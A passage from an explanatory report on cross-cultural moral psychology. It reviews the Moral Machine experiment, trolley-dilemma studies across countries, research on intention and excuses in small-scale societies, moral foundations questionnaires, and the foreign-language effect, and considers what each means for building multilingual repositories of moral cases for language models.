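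The AMCE is an average over decisions, so 74.5% could mean that three quarters of users always spare the young or that every user does so three quarters of the time. It also depends on which groups the program pairs. In the main analysis, young characters never faced other young characters. Awad and colleagues calculate that the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species would be about half as large if such evenly matched dilemmas had equal weight in the data.

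### Three clusters of countries

To find countries with similar preferences, Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and described each by its nine AMCEs. They standardised each AMCE by subtracting its average across countries and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries are spread. They then calculated the straight-line distance between each pair of countries in the resulting nine-dimensional space. A clustering program started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added least to the variation within groups. These merges form a tree with three main branches.

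| Cluster | Typical members | How its users differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preferences for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France, some territories once under French rule | Weaker preference for humans over pets; stronger preferences for women, the young, the fit and people of higher status |

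The clusters hardly differ in how strongly their users favour pedestrians over passengers, or people who cross legally over people who don't.

Standardising the scores makes the clusters look further apart than they do in the raw numbers. It gives each factor equal weight, so a gap of a few percentage points on whether to swerve can separate two countries as much as a far larger gap on whether to spare humans over pets. This is a reasonable way to look for patterns, but a chart of standardised scores can make a difference between 70% and 80% look like a fundamental moral disagreement.

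The cluster names also fit only loosely. Awad and colleagues compared their results with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into cultural groups by their answers to an international survey of values. When they divided their tree into nine clusters to match the map's nine groups, about 59% of countries belonged to the cultural group that was most common in their cluster. This was a far better match than 1,000 random groupings produced, but about four in ten countries still didn't fit. Brazil was in a cluster with Poland, Russia and Ukraine, and Vietnam was in one with the United Kingdom and the United States. The three clusters would therefore be a weak basis for deciding which verdicts a Brazilian or Vietnamese user should get.

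### Whether language explains the clusters

France shares a cluster with several of its former colonies, possibly because the French version of the website influenced the answers. The dilemmas are mainly pictures, and users see a written description only if they click a button. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the clustering without the responses for which users had opened the description. The same three clusters appeared, with small changes mostly among countries connected with France. Spain is in the Western cluster, with Portugal and other European countries, although it shares a language with most of Latin America.

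These results make it unlikely that the wording of the descriptions produced the clusters. Language could still have had some effect, because even users who ignored the descriptions saw the site's headings and instructions in some language. Users who opened the descriptions also showed stronger preferences than those who did not. The text may have helped them recognise the characters, or more attentive users may have been more likely to open it. Repositories such as Social Chemistry consist entirely of text, so their makers cannot run a picture-only check.

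### What the differences between countries go with

Awad and colleagues compared countries' preferences with measures of culture and institutions using Spearman's rho, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The broadest measure was cultural distance from the United States, calculated from the World Values Survey. Countries whose survey answers differed more from Americans' also tended to differ more from the United States in their Moral Machine choices (rho = 0.49). The link remained after accounting for geographical distance, but the two distances together explained only about 18% of the variation among 65 countries.

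Users in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group (rho = 0.50) and the young (rho = 0.43). Awad and colleagues link the weaker preference for the young in collectivistic countries to respect for older people. They think this split may be an obstacle to universal rules for machines, because number and age probably matter most to policymakers. The measure of individualism is narrow, since the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived it from 30 questions that he put mostly to IBM employees.

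People in countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the World Bank's rule-of-law index was associated with a 3.4-percentage-point increase in sparing people who cross legally (rho = 0.30), and richer countries showed the same tendency. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who often see others break rules without punishment become more tolerant of it. If they are right, the importance of whether a pedestrian had a green light depends on how traffic works where the person judging lives. Sorting countries into the three regional clusters would hide this pattern, because the clusters barely differ on legal crossing.

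In countries with greater income inequality, users favoured people of higher status more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape moral preferences, or that a society's attitude to equality may shape both how equal its incomes are and how its users answer. They add in the supplementary material that high-status people may be overrepresented among the users, especially in unequal countries. If so, the correlation would partly reflect who visited the website rather than what the country's people think.

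Users in nearly all countries spared women more often than men, but the preference was stronger in countries with better women's health and survival, where women live longer relative to men and fewer girls are missing because of sex-selective abortion or infanticide. Awad and colleagues interpret this to mean that people see men as more expendable in societies that devalue women's lives less.

None of these correlations establishes a cause, and Awad and colleagues do not claim that they do. The correlations also describe countries, not individuals. An individualistic country may have a high score for saving the larger group even if its most individualistic citizens are not the ones who prefer it. In a separate analysis of 492,921 users who had given their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, the team found that none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.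 For example, men and women both favoured saving women, but women did so more strongly.

### Who the users were

The Moral Machine's users were self-selected, according to Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2018), a form on which the team documented its methods. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that they meant the site only as a companion survey for a paper published the day the site launched. Of the roughly 586,000 users who gave demographic details, 27% were women. Most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

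A large pool of judges can still be skewed, and this one was also skewed by country. The best-represented country supplied 448,125 respondents, about a fifth of the total, while the smallest in the cluster analysis supplied 101. Awad and colleagues discuss giving each country equal weight, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India, or weighting countries by population, which would let a few large ones dominate. They consider both options, as well as leaving the data alone, defensible but open to criticism.

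The team tested whether a more representative American sample would have answered differently. They sorted American users into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each group by its share of the population in census data. They dropped 20 groups that had no users and that together make up less than 4% of the population. The reweighting made little difference except to the preference for pedestrians, and the strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

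This test, known as post-stratification, is reassuring about only one country, because the team did not repeat it for the other 129. It assumes, for example, that a 60-year-old woman on a low income who found the website resembles other women of her age and income who did not. That assumption is probably least safe where few people were online or could easily use one of the website's ten languages. If young, educated internet users in different countries are more alike than their older neighbours are, the experiment underestimates how much whole populations differ.

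Estimates for countries with few respondents are also imprecise. Suppose 101 respondents each complete one session and so judge two age dilemmas, giving 202 decisions. If they spare the younger group 74.5% of the time, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.745 × 0.255 ÷ 202), or about 3 points. The AMCE changes twice as fast as the percentage, so its 95% margin of error is about ±0.12, or more if each person's two answers tend to agree. Since most countries lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, chance alone could move a country with few respondents from the middle of the range to either end. The clustering still gives such a country the same weight as one with hundreds of thousands of respondents.

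Finally, the researchers assigned users to countries by internet address, so a Filipino nurse working in Qatar would count as a judge from Qatar.

### The missing option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that a car should ignore age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this omission made users appear to want to favour some people over others. In their first study, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom simpler questions. Half chose between two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

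People given two options leaned the same way as Moral Machine respondents, but when there was a third option, equal treatment, most people chose it on nearly every question. A second study with 843 Americans replaced that option with one that mentioned killing, which said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. The table combines figures from Bigman and Gray's paper with figures that Paulo and colleagues report from its supplementary tables.

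| Question | Two options: chose to save the first group | Three options: chose equal treatment | Three options, reworded: chose equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, and the other also used personal features such as age and status. Nearly 90% chose the first car. Bigman and Gray argue that if the website had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars on the road.

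In the same issue of *Nature*, the Moral Machine team objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the word "kill" appeared in every option except the one for equal treatment. An equally accurate wording, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", sounds much worse. They pointed out that when Bigman and Gray reworded the option, its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of this fall may be due to the second study's participants, who came from a different pool and included no British people.

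The team also published data that they had held back. After a session, users who agreed to explain their decisions saw a slider for each factor. The age slider, for instance, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the middle gave both equal weight. Among 585,531 users, the most common position for species, number, age and legal crossing was not the middle, so these preferences persisted. For gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians against passengers, where the original preferences were weak, the most common position was the middle. Social status was the exception, because users had favoured executives over homeless people in their choices but most often put the slider in the middle when they could state a preference directly.

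Paulo and colleagues find the slider data less convincing than the team does. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, and users may hesitate to contradict those choices. They also note that "equally" could mean either that the car ignores who people are and stays in its lane, or that it picks a victim at random. Choosing at random between a large group and a small one would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted to save fewer people.

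The two sides therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests. Preferences about gender, fitness and status mostly disappear when people can reject them, while the preference for saving more lives remains. The two sides disagree about age, where the most common answer changes with the method. In a case repository, the list of permitted answers is therefore part of the case, because the same person may answer "spare the child" or "ignore age" depending on what the form allows.

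All of Bigman and Gray's participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so their studies do not show whether the wish for equal treatment varies by country. The Moral Machine's three clusters of countries might look different if every user had been able to choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that preferences may vary across cultures, but argue that a forced choice is a poor way to detect a preference for equality in any country.

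### The results and rules for cars

When the experiment appeared, Germany was the only country with official guidance on such crashes. Awad and colleagues compare their results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, as most users did. Users also strongly favoured sacrificing a few people to save many, but Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may do this. Rule 9 also prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with users' preference for saving the young.

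Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should expect to explain themselves if a car kills a child to save an adult. They do not conclude that Germany should change its rule. They warn against taking the data as the "final word on societal preferences" and hope that governments will hold inclusive consultations. In a supplementary footnote, they say they do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

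The Moral Machine researchers call the preferences for humans, for more lives and for younger lives possible building blocks of machine ethics. In the accepted manuscript, they look forward to machines that "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community decides on. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Paulo and colleagues discuss at length, called the project useless. He argues that it treats quick, uninformed clicks as public morality, and that votes can no more settle an ethical question than they can settle the shape of the earth. Paulo and colleagues reply that the researchers never meant a poll to decide what is right, and that lawmakers in a democracy may legitimately want to know what people prefer. They agree that a majority's preference needs a check when it targets a minority. For example, a vote to save the elderly would not settle the matter in a population that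 is 70% elderly.

### From car crashes to ordinary moral cases

The experiment shows that people in different countries can give measurably different verdicts on the same case, and that these differences partly follow known cultural and institutional patterns. It also shows that countries can differ in degree while majorities in nearly all of them take the same side. It is uncertain how far either finding extends to other kinds of case. A later study in 42 countries used classic trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley threatens several people, and the MultiTP benchmark puts similar dilemmas to language models in many languages. Both stay close to the subject of the original experiment.

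Ordinary moral cases differ from these dilemmas in ways that may change how much societies disagree. A user of the Moral Machine knows for certain who will die and can see each person's age and occupation. A nurse who wonders whether to tell a patient's daughter the diagnosis does not know how the daughter will react, what the patient would want or whether the family will find out anyway. People in two countries may agree on whether honesty matters but expect different consequences from telling her. The dilemmas also contain no promises, debts, insults, marriages or employers, so a repository's makers cannot learn from the results whether users in Japan and Mexico would judge a broken promise alike.

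Awad and colleagues also made all the characters strangers to the user, rather than varying whether a victim was the user's spouse or relative. They had found in earlier work that such relationships had little effect on preferences about self-driving cars, but all the participants were American. In a case about lending money to an uncle, societies may differ most over how much the relationship matters.

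## Which moral judgments hold across societies

Three things about moral cases could be the same everywhere: their *ranking* from most to least acceptable, the *level* of approval (the share of people who find the act in a case acceptable), and the *relevance* of a feature, such as kinship, to the verdict. Two societies may share a ranking but differ in level. For example, people in both may agree that it is worse to refuse a loan to an uncle than to a neighbour, even if 80% condemn refusing the uncle in one society and only 40% do in the other.

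The level of acceptance for case *c*, written *p(c)*, is the share of people in a society who accept the act in that case. The ranking is the order of cases by *p(c)*. A feature is relevant if adding or removing it, with the rest of the case unchanged, changes *p(c)*. Lowering *p(c)* by 10 percentage points in every case changes every level but not the ranking. If two cases differ in only one feature and two societies rank them the same way, that feature shifts acceptance in the same direction in both societies.

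### The same order in 42 countries

The largest test of ranking comes from the Moral Machine website. Besides its self-driving car cases, the site offered a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a man can save five people from a runaway boxcar, but doing so kills one other person. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three versions between June 2017 and March 2019. Participants saw the versions in random order, as pictures with text in one of ten languages, and chose what the man should do. The last column averages the countries' results.

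| Version | What the man can do | How the one person dies | Chose the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the boxcar to a side track | As a side effect of saving the five | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it to a side track that leads back to the five | The person's body stops the boxcar | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge | The person's body slows the boxcar | 51% |

Participants in every country chose the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. Smaller studies had left some doubt about this order. Many Labs 2, an earlier project in 19 countries, found a significant preference for Switch over Loop in only 11 of them. The order was reversed, though not significantly, in two countries with very few participants. Awad and colleagues required at least 200 participants per country. The gap between Switch and Loop was small and about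 the same across countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among these countries, so culture probably affects how strongly people object to pushing someone.

Awad and colleagues conclude that basic cognitive processes explain the order better than cultural norms do. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, since every society might have developed a norm against pushing people to their deaths.

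The sample is also narrow. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who answered an optional survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. More than half of the 42 countries are European, and none is African. The study therefore shows that young, educated internet users in many countries share a ranking, but not necessarily that whole populations do.

### Personal force and intention

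In Footbridge, unlike Switch, the man uses his own strength against the victim and uses the victim's death to save the others. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, tried to separate these two features by repeating an American experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries. In the original experiment, people objected more to a sacrifice that required personal force, and force mattered more when the killer intended the death.

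Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three groups of countries, which Bago and colleagues call Eastern, Southern and Western, as the Moral Machine team did. The interaction between force and intention was clear in the Western group, but in the other two the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. This is the study's main weakness, and it leaves open whether Eastern and Southern participants combine force and intention differently. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, the simpler preference for Switch over Footbridge appeared in all 45 countries.

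People may also refuse to push for different reasons, either because they believe killing is wrong or because they would rather not act at all. Both refusals get the same score on a standard trolley problem. The review presents a method, the CNI model, that estimates separately how much consequences, moral norms and a general preference for inaction influence people's answers.

There is less evidence on how people rank more ordinary acts, and it is older. The supplement to *Is it good to cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) lists a study in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial offences. They broadly agreed on the order of the offences and on how far society should tolerate each one. However, using a list of offences makes agreement more likely, because it already leaves out most acts that one society condemns and another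 permits.

### Why levels differ

Levels of endorsement varied across societies, although the order was constant. Awad and colleagues link this variation to *relational mobility*, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. In a society with low mobility, a person who alienates friends or relatives has few chances to replace them. Earlier experiments had found that people have less trust in someone who endorses the sacrifice in a trolley problem. The researchers therefore expected people in low-mobility societies to endorse it less often, either because they hide an unpopular opinion or because they never come to hold it.

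In the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, support for the sacrifice tended to be higher where mobility was higher. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the association persisted after the researchers accounted for individualism, national income and religiosity. Asian countries produced most of the pattern, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.95. But the reported significance levels imply that this calculation included only six Asian countries, and the 95% confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.05 to 0.98. The explanation also assumes that endorsing a sacrifice harms a person's reputation in low-mobility societies, but the experiments on trust took place in Western, high-mobility ones.

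The same data undermine a common way of measuring cultural difference. Many earlier studies compared the United States with China or Japan and treated the result as a difference between West and East. Americans endorsed the sacrifice far more often than Chinese or Japanese participants, but Americans are among the Westerners most willing to endorse it, and Chinese and Japanese participants are among the least willing Asians. Awad and colleagues warn that such comparisons may have exaggerated the overall gap between West and East. A repository's makers would repeat this mistake if they recruited one pool of American judges and one of Chinese judges and labeled their verdicts "Western" and "Eastern".

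Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, gave versions of Switch and Footbridge to 94 English and 94 Chinese participants, each in their own language. As in earlier research, both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push. Chinese participants were less willing than English ones to flip the switch, but the two groups were about equally unwilling to push. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

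Jiang and Harvey also asked how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice acceptable. The two groups' estimates did not differ significantly, although Chinese participants were less willing to act themselves. A repository that asks judges to predict public opinion may therefore miss a difference that would appear if it asked what they would do. The study is small, and its Chinese participants were on average 13 years younger than its English ones, so it cannot establish why the answers differed. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants worried more about blame. They cite earlier research in which Chinese participants who would not flip the switch most often explained that they had no right to intervene. If this explanation is correct, part of the difference between the groups arises because the story leaves unclear whether a bystander has any authority over the tracks.

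Small-scale societies also differ in how far they accept sacrificing one person to save many. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, favoured such sacrifices less than Canadians did. In contrast, *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of them among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

### Why a shared ranking does not settle a verdict

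A repository that stores yes-or-no verdicts needs a threshold, and the simplest is to record a case as "acceptable" if more than half of the judges approve. By this rule, Switch and Loop are acceptable in most of the 42 countries, because their average approval is far above 50%. Average approval for Footbridge is only 51%, so a country slightly below average has a majority against pushing. Approval varies so much between countries that the verdict on Footbridge is almost certainly "acceptable" in some and not in others.

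The table illustrates this with the share of countries that would store "unacceptable" under two thresholds. The calculation uses the study's averages and assumes that countries' levels follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Version | Average approval | Threshold of one half | Threshold of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | Under 1% | 8% |
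| Loop | 72% | 1% | 30% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 46% | 94% |

If a repository counted an action as acceptable only when at least half of a country's participants approved of it, nearly half of the countries would reject pushing, even though all of them rank the three versions identically. With a threshold of two thirds, almost all would reject pushing, and the countries would split on Loop instead. The amount of disagreement in a repository therefore depends partly on the threshold its makers choose. With a threshold of one half, it would store opposite verdicts for two countries with 49% and 51% approval, although their people hardly differ. Even with 200 participants in each country, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the samples would not show whether a majority in either country approves.

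Comparisons between acts are safer to use across societies than verdicts on single acts. The entry "pushing the person is less acceptable than diverting the boxcar" would match the majority pattern in all 42 countries. It could help train a model to rank the acts by acceptability, but it would not establish whether the model should advise against pushing.

### How much intention matters

The trolley studies vary only a few features, and the man in them always knows what he is doing, so they don't test how people judge harm done by mistake. Philosophers and psychologists have often assumed that people everywhere judge someone who poisons a well by accident less harshly than someone who does it deliberately. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight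 were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

Each participant heard four short stories, one each about hitting someone, poisoning a well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. The researchers varied what participants were told about why the person acted. In one version he acted on purpose, and in another by accident. Two other versions left out his intention but gave him a motive for or against the act. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what others would think of him.

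Across all societies, intention or a motive made the odds of a rating one point harsher about five times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 83%. The factor was about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, where the effect was not quite significant. The overall effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The importance of intention varied most between societies for theft and hardly at all for the food taboo.

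In a second set of stories, a man hit somebody for one of five reasons that might excuse him.

| Reason | Story | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | The other man attacked him | Softened it in every society |
| Necessity | He needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire | Softened it in every society |
| Mistake | He tried to stop a fight that was only play | Large in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, none on Yasawa |
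| Insanity | He had a history of mental illness | Large in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, none on Yasawa |
| Different moral beliefs | He thought hitting a weak person would toughen him | Did not soften it in any society |

Barrett and colleagues therefore reject the strong claim that people everywhere weigh intentions in most moral judgments, especially those about harm. They accept the weaker claim that reasons for acting play some role in moral judgment in every society. This difference affects a repository's variations as well as its seed cases. If a language model changes "took the bag on purpose" to "mistook the bag for his own", the new case may need a milder verdict in Los Angeles but the same verdict as before elsewhere.

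### Different judgments or different readings

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to this conclusion in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. He doubts that words such as "bad person" or "punish" are similar enough across languages to compare ratings numerically. He also notes that the Yasawans rated all the acts in the first set of stories about equally mildly, perhaps because they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story takes place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another.

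Barrett conceded in reply that some, much or even all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories. He defended the study as a systematic measurement of the variation, which others could later explain. The second set of stories gives him some support, because Yasawans treated self-defence and necessity as excuses, which they could not have done by always pointing to the middle. But this does not show that they understood the theft story as the researchers intended.

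Barrett later revised this interpretation. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Barrett and Saxe argue that societies cannot be ranked on a single scale by how much they care about intentions. In the 2016 data, the effect of intention varied about as much between types of story as between societies. How harshly each society judged each type of story varied more than twice as much as either.

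Barrett and Saxe's examples include American law, which ignores intention in some areas. A driver who did not notice the speed limit has still broken it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet Malagasy adults distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose. Barrett and Saxe also suggest that people who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put any unfamiliar substance in a well. These people might excuse reasonable mistakes in general but not consider this one reasonable.

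This interpretation fits the evidence better than a ranking of whole cultures. It also means that a repository's makers have to ask whether intention is a key dimension for each type of case, not just once for an entire society. General differences between societies may still exist. Barrett and Saxe cite a reanalysis in which people from societies with tighter kinship ties excused mistakes less on average.

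Other features of a case seem to affect moral judgments in more societies. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people condemned a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. Five of the seven societies were small-scale. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found roughly similar effects in Seoul and Los Angeles, although Koreans more often blamed the circumstances and Americans the wrongdoer's character. Few everyday cases in a repository specify what local authorities think, so judges in different places may make different assumptions about it.

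### Shared values in 60 societies

A broader claim about relevance is that some kinds of behaviour count in an act's favour everywhere. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do, to derive seven behaviours that it predicts people in all cultures will approve of: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting prior possession.

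To test this, Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. Where the descriptions included a judgment of these behaviours, it was positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, with similar frequency in every region of the world.

*Universals of Morality (without God)* (Godfrey, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Whitehouse describes the one apparent exception, a society in which people admired a certain kind of stealing because it was a brave assertion of dominance. He interprets this as bravery taking priority over property. The theory allows for such conflicts and predicts that people will condemn cooperative behaviour only when it obstructs some larger form of cooperation. This flexibility is also the main objection to the theory,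 because if a critic finds a society that approves of theft, a defender can always reply that another of the seven values outweighed property.

A typical moral case in a repository sets one of these values against another. An official who can give a job to her nephew or to a better-qualified stranger must choose between helping kin and being fair. People everywhere may approve of both and still disagree about whom she should hire. Even a single value can support different rules. Earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues cite found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, which the theory counts as a form of reciprocity. The researchers searched for only seven cooperative behaviours, so the study also provides little evidence about moral rules unrelated to cooperation.

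### Comparing values by questionnaire

Moral foundations theory proposes a small set of concerns from which cultures build their moralities. Researchers also use these concerns to analyse language models' verdicts. One concern is purity, which can account for rules that harm and fairness do not cover. Anthropologists found, for example, that Brahmins in India consider it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A repository of moral cases designed around only harm and fairness would have no feature for recording when the son cut his hair.

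The theory's original questionnaire was poorly suited to comparing countries. A loyalty score of 4 means the same thing in Iran and the United States only if the questions relate to loyalty in the same way in both countries and people use the scale in the same way. A test in 27 countries found that the short version did not meet this standard. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) therefore developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 with participants from 25 populations, who answered in their local languages. They ran three studies with 3,360, 3,902 and 1,410 people.

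The new version of the questionnaire measures six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. It replaces the old category of fairness with equality, which favours equal shares, and proportionality, which favours rewards that match contributions. Two societies can both value fairness and still disagree about whether the hardest worker should get more. Atari and colleagues report that the questionnaire worked well across the populations, but that the connections between the concerns varied and different concerns had the most influence in different places.

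The participants still came only from the part of each population educated enough to complete an online survey, a limitation the researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). The questionnaire is also limited to general concerns and principles rather than detailed cases. If a country scored high on both loyalty and proportionality, a repository's makers would know to mention family ties and qualifications in a hiring case, but they would still need local judges to decide whether the official may hire her nephew.

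## What changes when a case moves into another language

A repository might have a case, written only in English, about whether an official may hire her nephew. To get judgments from people in other countries, the repository's makers can show the case to those who know English, translate it, adapt it to local conditions, or ask local people to write their own. Each choice can change the verdict even if nobody's moral views differ.

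### Judging in a foreign language

Recruiting judges who read English is the cheapest option, and PRISM and D3CODE largely relied on it. However, people may judge a case differently in a foreign language, which psychologists call the moral foreign-language effect. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated it with the footbridge version of the trolley problem.

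Their first experiment involved 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel who had learned a foreign language after childhood. The researchers randomly gave each person the dilemma in either their native or their foreign language. In the native language, 20% chose to push the man off the bridge, compared with 33% in the foreign language. The Israeli group of only 18 people had a much larger gap, 10% compared with 75%, but without that group the figures were still 21% and 31%.

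The second experiment compared 328 native English speakers who knew Spanish with 397 native Spanish speakers who knew English. The table gives the share who would push.

| | Read the case in English | Read the case in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Reading in Spanish raised the share of people willing to sacrifice one person for the group only among those for whom Spanish was a foreign language. This contradicts the explanation that Spanish made people readier to do so by reminding them of collectivist norms.

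Careless guessing does not explain the results either. Across both groups, the share who would push rose from 18% to 44% in the foreign language. Random answers move a group towards 50%, so about 81% of the foreign-language readers would have had to guess to produce this rise. The same amount of guessing would have lowered support for diverting the trolley in the switch version from 81% to about 56%, but it was 80%. However, everyone in a classroom read the same language, so differences between classes may have added to the gap, and the significance tests treated all 725 students as independent.

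Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens emotional reactions. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) also found more support for the sacrifice in the footbridge version and no change in the switch version. But the foreign language dampened emotions in both versions, and this did not account for the change in judgment. In further scenarios, language affected judgments when an act violated a social or moral norm. Geipel and colleagues therefore suggest that people have less access to their knowledge of norms in a foreign language. If they are right, the effect could extend to many everyday cases that involve no killing. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) continues research on the mechanism by testing whether people feel less sure of their first answer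 in a foreign language.

The effect is probably much smaller than Costa and colleagues' second experiment suggests. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) found it only in dilemmas with direct physical contact, and even there it was below the usual benchmark for a small effect. If that benchmark is a standardised difference of 0.2, it corresponds to a rise from 20% to about 26%. The effect also varies with language skill. In the second experiment, the gap was 32 points among less proficient readers and 20 points among more proficient ones. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) reports that proficiency and comprehension also matter among Russian speakers of English.

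Even a small shift can change the verdict a repository stores. Suppose 47% of people in one country would accept an act when reading in their own language, and reading in English adds 5 points. The repository will record 52% and store "acceptable". American judges read in their native language and show no such shift, so part of the gap between the two countries will come from one group reading in a foreign language. The distortion would be largest where judges' English is weakest, but requiring better English skews the pool towards educated people. The research concentrates on sacrificial dilemmas, so it provides no ready correction for ordinary cases. Repository makers who cannot avoid English can at least record each judge's native language and English proficiency.

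### Three ways to produce a local version

If judges are to read in their own language, somebody has to produce the text. The three methods preserve different parts of the original.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | Events, people and institutions | Words and what they imply | Judges assess a foreign or garbled situation |
| Adaptation | The intended moral conflict | Names, institutions, customs | New details change the moral question |
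| Native writing | At most the topic and the instructions | Situation, wording and key dimensions | A difference between cases looks like a difference between societies |

In one case from the UniMoral dataset, a police officer named Kevin has orders to arrest his cousin for a serious crime. The evidence is circumstantial, and the actual perpetrator is still free. Kevin can arrest his cousin or wait and investigate further.

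### Literal translation

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025), the paper that introduced UniMoral, prints Kevin's case in English, Chinese and Russian. Chinese has no general word for "cousin", so the translation program had to use a specific one. In the story it used *tángxiōng*, an older male cousin on the father's side, but in the first option it used *biǎoxiōngdì*, male cousins through the mother or the father's sister, which cannot describe the same man. The second option has a worse error. The printed Chinese text describes the risk that the criminal will strike again but omits the action, which is to hold off and investigate. The paper presents this text as the program's output, and people checked the translations before the judges saw them, so the judges may have read a corrected version.

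The case would still be foreign after these faults were corrected. A Chinese judge reads about an officer named Kevin and has to guess which country's police rules apply to him. If she believes no police force would let him handle a relative's case, she may choose an option for reasons unrelated to family loyalty.

Only the judgments in UniMoral are native, although people sometimes describe the whole dataset that way. Kumar and Jurgens started from 16 dilemmas in three psychological tests, such as whether Heinz may steal a drug for his dying wife. Meta's language model Llama then wrote English variations, each driven by one of nine factors such as emotions, law or sacred values. Another 200 situations came from five Reddit forums, including r/AmItheAsshole. Llama rephrased the posts as dilemmas, and the researchers grouped a sample into 200 clusters by topic and took one from each. The translation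 program SeamlessM4T translated everything into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

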